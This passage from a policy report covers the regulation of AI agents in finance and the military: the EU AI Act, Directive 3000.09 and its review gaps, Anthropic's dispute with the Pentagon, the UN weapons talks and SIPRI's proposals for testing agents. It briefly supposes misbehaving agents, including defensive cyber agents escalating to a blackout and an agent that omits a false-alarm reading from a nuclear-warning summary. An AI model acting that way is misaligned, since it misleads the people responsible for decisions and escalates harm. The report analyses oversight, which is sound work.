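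The duty on managers is weaker in practice than it looks. Good governance can reduce the risk from an unpredictable agent but cannot remove it, so a regulator will find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure. Detailed monitoring can even increase a manager's exposure, because the records may be evidence that the firm knew about a problem and failed to act, so a manager might prefer not to know about problems. Regulators could weaken that incentive by requiring firms to keep the records and treating missing records as a separate breach.

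The EU AI Act requires a firm that uses a "high-risk" system to assign competent, trained people to oversee it. The firm must also monitor the system, keep logs and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can disregard their output or stop them. Under the Act, that person should also be aware of automation bias.

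The duty covers only certain financial uses, mainly judging individuals' creditworthiness (except to detect fraud) and assessing risk and setting prices for their life and health insurance. Trading shares and moving a company's cash are not on the high-risk list. The oversight duty will therefore do more to protect loan applicants from unfair refusals than to protect markets from agents that sell at the same time. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the duty's start date, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

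### Existing rules or new ones

The Bank has so far preferred technology-neutral rules, which set the same requirements for a firm whether it uses a person, a spreadsheet or an agent. When the Bank and the FCA consulted firms in 2022, many respondents said existing rules did not prevent them from adopting AI safely. Such rules are also harder to avoid. A rule that applied only to AI agents would not have covered Knight Capital's router, which did not use AI, and firms could dispute whether a program counts as an agent. A detailed rule could also be out of date by the time it took effect.

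Reed and colleagues argue for new rules that would bring more of the AI supply chain within regulation. Existing rules rely on a firm understanding its systems well enough to foresee and control the risks. With an agent, that knowledge is divided among the company that trained the model, the company that adapted it, and the bank, which knows most about how it will use the agent. Microsoft, which funded the research, would probably face more regulation under this proposal, so the funding is not an obvious reason to doubt the conclusion.

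They also argue that regulators learn less from punishing a firm afterwards than they used to, because an agent may not repeat the same mistake under the same conditions. This is a good argument for testing agents before use and monitoring them continuously. Their account of herding is less convincing. They write that people's correlated behaviour is always intentional, and that competition between firms and competition law deter it. But human traders also copy one another without any agreement, as the London professionals did in the experiment on herding. Regulators have never fully solved this problem, and agents could make herding faster and larger.

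The case for new rules is fairly weak for failures inside one firm, since the SEC already had a suitable rule when Knight Capital failed, and Knight had not followed it properly. The case is much stronger for failures between firms, because no senior manager is responsible for the combined effect of several firms' agents. Payments may be the first area to change. Breeden said in June that the Treasury would consult on how payment regulation should adapt to agents.

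A modest first rule for markets would require firms to tell the regulator which model, main data sources and automatic limits each trading agent uses. The regulator could then see, for example, that agents holding a third of a bond issue would all stop buying at the same price, and ask some of the firms to choose a different limit. The disclosures would not reveal undocumented behaviour, and the regulator would have to protect a database that would be useful to market manipulators. They would at least help the Bank decide which agents to test together.

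## Safeguards and disputes over military AI

A bank that gives an AI agent too much authority answers to an outside regulator, but armed forces mostly write their own rules on autonomy, decide which systems those rules cover, and grant the exceptions. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, contains some of the most detailed public rules. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

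### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets by itself, even if an operator can override it. A Patriot battery in automatic mode therefore qualifies, even when its crew is supervising it closely. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. For example, a drone is semi-autonomous if it attacks six tanks that an operator has picked out beside a bridge, but autonomous if it searches for and attacks any tank of the same model.

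Weapons of both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text, and the Arms Control Association noted the same omission. The department was reluctant to change the phrase, which CNAS (2023) described as a centrepiece of the US position in UN talks. One official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech.

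The phrase doesn't require a human in the loop. An officer could exercise judgement at noon by telling a drone to attack any enemy tank in a ten-kilometre square before 2 p.m., and then take no further part. But other provisions make the phrase more specific. The weapon must keep to the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs, which the system performs, and how to switch functions off. Such controls might have prevented the F/A-18 shooting, in which an officer apparently didn't realise that readying the launchers would fire a missile. However, no provision sets a minimum time for an operator to think.

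Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which arises when parts of a system interact in ways that nobody programmed. Changes to a weapon already in service require further tests to confirm that its safety features still work. This testing could become a heavy burden if a weapon uses a language model whose supplier releases a new version every few months.

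Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design, the risk to bystanders, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretaries for policy and acquisition and the vice chairman look for evidence that the controls, training and tests were good enough. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission or intended targets requires both reviews again.

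Some weapons are exempt from these senior reviews, though not from the testing. They include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The exemption for defensive systems is reasonable because such attacks leave little time to respond, but it would probably cover Patriot, which killed three friendly aircrew while being used for this kind of defence. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for urgent military need.

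### AI agents outside the directive

The directive binds only the Defense Department and doesn't apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that the CIA, which has played an active role in drone strikes abroad, is exempt, as are police and border agencies. The table applies the directive to six hypothetical systems, some of which the department's lawyers might classify differently.

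| Hypothetical system | Likely position under the directive | Two senior reviews? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of one model | Autonomous weapon | Yes |
| Missile that homes in on a tank an operator chose | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship | Autonomous weapon, exempt as local defence | No |
| Agent that ranks buildings for a commander to attack | Not a weapon, or a semi-autonomous part of one | No |
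| Agent that books fuel and trucks for an attack | Not a weapon | No |
| Cyber defence agent that disables foreign servers | Excluded as a cyber capability | No |

The ranking agent does not need senior review, however the department classifies it. If it is ordinary software, the directive doesn't apply. If it is part of a weapon, finding and prioritising targets count as semi-autonomous functions, which are exempt from the review as long as an operator keeps control over the selection. That exemption made sense for software that sorted the objects on a radar screen, but it makes less sense for an agent that reduces thousands of possible targets to three options. Maven, which recommended the school in Minab as a target, would probably not have needed a senior review either.

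The exclusion of cyber capabilities matters most for escalation between states. The directive would not require a review of the two defensive agents in the earlier example, which went from a scan to a blackout in 70 seconds, although other rules might restrict them.

An agent that coordinates other software is harder to classify. Suppose a commander tells an agent to clear a valley of air defences by dawn. The agent has one program find the radars, another assign a drone to each, and a third launch the drones. Each drone looks semi-autonomous because it attacks only the coordinates it receives, but the agent chose those coordinates when a human operator should have. The definition ought to cover this arrangement, since the combination selects and engages targets by itself. But someone first has to recognise the combination as a single weapon. If three offices each own one of the programs,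 it might be that none of them submits the whole system for review, just as no vendor saw the bank's entire payment chain.

Testing has a similar gap, because the directive requires developers to look for emergent behaviour in a weapon but not in planning software that sends the weapon its targets. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) warn in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that emergent behaviour by agents in battlefield management systems, the software that links sensors, units and weapons, could lead to unreliable intelligence or inaccurate targeting.

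The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons appears to still be in force in December 2026. There is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons", but Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's definitions need only an update. A modest update could require a senior review for any software that decides which targets a commander sees. A much broader definition might backfire. If it counted every program that sorts images as a weapon, the same few officials would face hundreds of reviews and might start approving systems without reading the files.

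### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Suppliers can also try to limit how armed forces use AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that his company was the first leading AI developer to deploy models on the government's classified networks, and that the department used Claude widely for work such as intelligence analysis.

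Anthropic prohibited two uses of its models, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, through both its contract terms and safeguards in the models, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove both limits and let it use the models "for any lawful purpose". Amodei replied that today's best AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". In late February 2026, Anthropic rejected new contract language from the Pentagon, saying it made "virtually no progress" on either concern, another Fortune (2026) article reported.

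President Trump then announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. This designation restricts the military's use of Claude and stops defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. The Defense Department relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

The courts reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful and considered it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found sufficient grounds for the department to treat continued use of Claude as a national security risk (Press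 Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao joined him and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The rulings concern different laws, so neither cancels the other, but the September ruling alone keeps the restrictions in place. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

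### Whether a supplier should set limits

The government's best argument is that voters, Congress and the courts can hold the Defense Department to account, whereas Anthropic is unelected. Another argument is that a supplier's safeguards could disrupt an operation. For example, a crew might switch a base's defences to automatic when 40 drones attack. If the software that assigns interceptors ran on a model whose safeguards treated this as a fully autonomous weapon, it might refuse in the middle of the attack. The department's own directive exempts this kind of defence from senior review, so a supplier could forbid what the department considers routine. A commander might also have to remember different limits for each of five suppliers.

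According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court majority agreed that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a commentary on a conservative legal blog, Eastman (2026) reads the ruling more broadly, as confirming that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

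Anthropic's best argument is that "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit. No US law bans fully autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 is internal policy that the department can waive or rewrite. A developer knows its models' weaknesses better than most customers do, and a company is normally free to decline a sale. The department could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor without restricting what its contractors use. Anthropic also says it does not want a role in operational decisions, and describes its two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use. An officer could know about such limits long before an attack.

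A supplier can limit military use of its model through contract terms or through safeguards built into the model. Lawyers can settle what a contract term means before anyone relies on the model. A built-in safeguard may have to interpret an ambiguous situation in seconds, and the government's objection is strongest in such cases. But a contract term alone is hard to enforce on a classified network, because the supplier may never learn how the military used its model. An independent inspector with a security clearance could check compliance without giving the supplier any power to interrupt an operation.

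Neither side's position would have changed much about the targeting described earlier. People approved the strikes in the Iran campaign, so Claude was not running a fully autonomous weapon there. Anthropic's exception, like the directive, applies when a machine makes the final choice, so neither prevents people from hurriedly approving a machine's recommendation.

The military can easily get around a single supplier's limits by turning to competitors such as xAI. More than 100 Google workers asked their company to adopt limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Fortune. If all the leading suppliers did so, the limits would be far more effective, but a few companies would have a veto over defence policy, which would strengthen the government's complaint. A law passed by Congress would bind both the department and every supplier, and would be made by legislators whom voters can remove.

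### The push for faster adoption in 2026

While the Anthropic case was in the courts, the president directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported on 8 June in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. Such an order can weaken oversight without changing any rule. If twice as many systems arrive for review and the number of reviewers and testers stays the same, they have half as much time for each one.

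On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A Pentagon memo of 30 November requires officials to consult Congress on the command's authorities by 31 December, propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command operating at a basic level by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

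The memo's mission statement is about building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and about "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy equipment that costs more than the drones. It doesn't mention human judgement or supervision. But Directive 3000.09 applies to every combatant command, so the new command would still need the required tests and approvals unless the department changed the directive or used its waiver.

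Outside oversight is less certain. Congress must authorise a new combatant command and could attach conditions, such as regular reports on unintended attacks. But under the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation doesn't arrive. The department could therefore start much of the work before Congress agrees on any conditions.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

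The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. The US and Russia resisted, as The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) had predicted.

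The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The head of Brazil's delegation complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

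The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Russia's argument has some merit, since an attacker's duty to verify a target applies even when software picks the target. But that duty does not specify how much time and information a supervisor needs, and investigators usually apply it after people have died. A treaty could set supervision requirements in advance.

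Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests that supporters could far outnumber opponents, although Jurist says the 98 either support binding rules or are open to negotiating them. These states could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as others did for landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty and could stay out of this one too. A treaty without them might still discourage other states from buying autonomous weapons, but it would do little about confrontations between those of two great powers.

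Even a binding CCW protocol could fail to cover most current uses of agents, because the UN's description of autonomous weapons, like the directive's, leaves out software that only recommends targets or plans logistics.

### The REAIM summit and nuclear weapons

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover a wider range of systems but produce only voluntary commitments. Spain hosted the third on 4–5 February 2026. SIPRI researchers spoke on panels about agentic AI and human agency, and presented a toolkit for keeping people in control of the use of force. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the summit's declaration and that the United States and China did not. A voluntary declaration should be easier to sign than a treaty, so the lack of support from these two countries is a discouraging sign for stricter agreements.

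Nuclear weapons are the main area in which rivals have agreed on human control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These statements are political commitments without inspections.

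The 2022 promise by the three Western powers covers more than the statement by Biden and Xi. Suppose an agent summarises data from missile-warning satellites but leaves out a reading that suggests a false alarm. The president believes the summary and orders a launch. This would be consistent with the statement by Biden and Xi, because a human controlled the decision. The 2022 promise would also require human involvement in preparing the warning, although an officer's glance at the summary might satisfy that requirement.

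Rivals could agree to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans partly because no leader wants to lose control of these weapons. They gain less from promising to keep AI out of warning and planning, because faster analysis might help them there and outsiders cannot see what software they use. The commitments are therefore probably most reliable for launch decisions, which states were unlikely to give to a machine anyway.

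### SIPRI's proposals for testing and norms

None of these measures requires anyone to test how one side's agents interact with another's. In their 2025 essay, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva of SIPRI point out that no framework requires or even enables AI laboratories to test their agents with those of other laboratories. The laboratories already use monitors and circuit breakers that call in a person, but these typically address risks from a single company's agents. The SIPRI researchers propose neutral "sandboxes", secure environments where agents from different developers could interact. They suggest that the UN's telecommunications agency, a network of government AI safety institutes or an industry group could coordinate the work.

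Shared tests would be valuable because, as with the five bond funds, testing agents separately can miss the danger. But the number of tests grows quickly. Ten developers with three agents each would have 30 agents, which form 435 pairs. Running every pair through 20 scenarios 100 times each would take 870,000 runs. Groups of three would add 4,060 combinations, and a new version of any agent would require fresh tests. The coordinators would have to concentrate on agents that are likely to interact, or that could do serious damage if they did.

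Commercial developers have reason to take part because a failure between two companies' agents could harm both companies. They would want to protect their trade secrets, but a neutral tester could run the agents without showing either company the other's instructions.

Rival armed forces would be much more reluctant. If a test showed that one state's cyber agent strikes back once it estimates the probability of an attack at more than 30%, an enemy could stay just below that threshold, or provoke a response by making an attack seem to come from someone else. A state could also submit a more cautious agent than the one it uses. Even an honest test of the underlying model might reveal little, because a few sentences of instructions could greatly change a model's choices in the crisis simulations.

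Allies could start testing how their agents interact without involving rivals. They already share some networks, and an error that passes between two allies' logistics agents would hurt both countries. Each alliance could also build a stand-in for a rival's agent from models the rival is likely to use. Chinese developers have released many of their models openly, so this wouldn't require China's cooperation. The stand-in would lack the real agent's secret instructions, but it could still expose glaring problems, such as two defensive agents that escalate whenever they interact.

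Rivals might agree sooner to the SIPRI researchers' other proposal, norms that guide how agents interact, because it would require them to reveal less. A useful precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, which set rules for US and Soviet ships and aircraft operating near one another without requiring either navy to disclose how its weapons worked. Both sides had reason to comply because neither wanted a collision to start a war, and each could see what the other's ships were doing.

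A comparable norm might require cyber agents to wait ten minutes and send a hotline message before entering another state's network. In the earlier example, duty officers read their first alerts after five minutes, so they would have had about five more to ask about the scan before B's agent did anything in A's network. The drawback is that a real attacker would also get those ten minutes. States could reduce this drawback by letting agents defend their own networks immediately and delaying only their actions abroad.

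Compliance would be harder to check than it is at sea. A warship that cuts across another's path is visible to both crews, but a state that finds foreign software in its network may not know who put it there or when. Rivals are therefore more likely to accept a norm that protects them even if the other side cheats. For example, a state that keeps its missile-warning data off civilian servers is safer whether or not its rival does the same.
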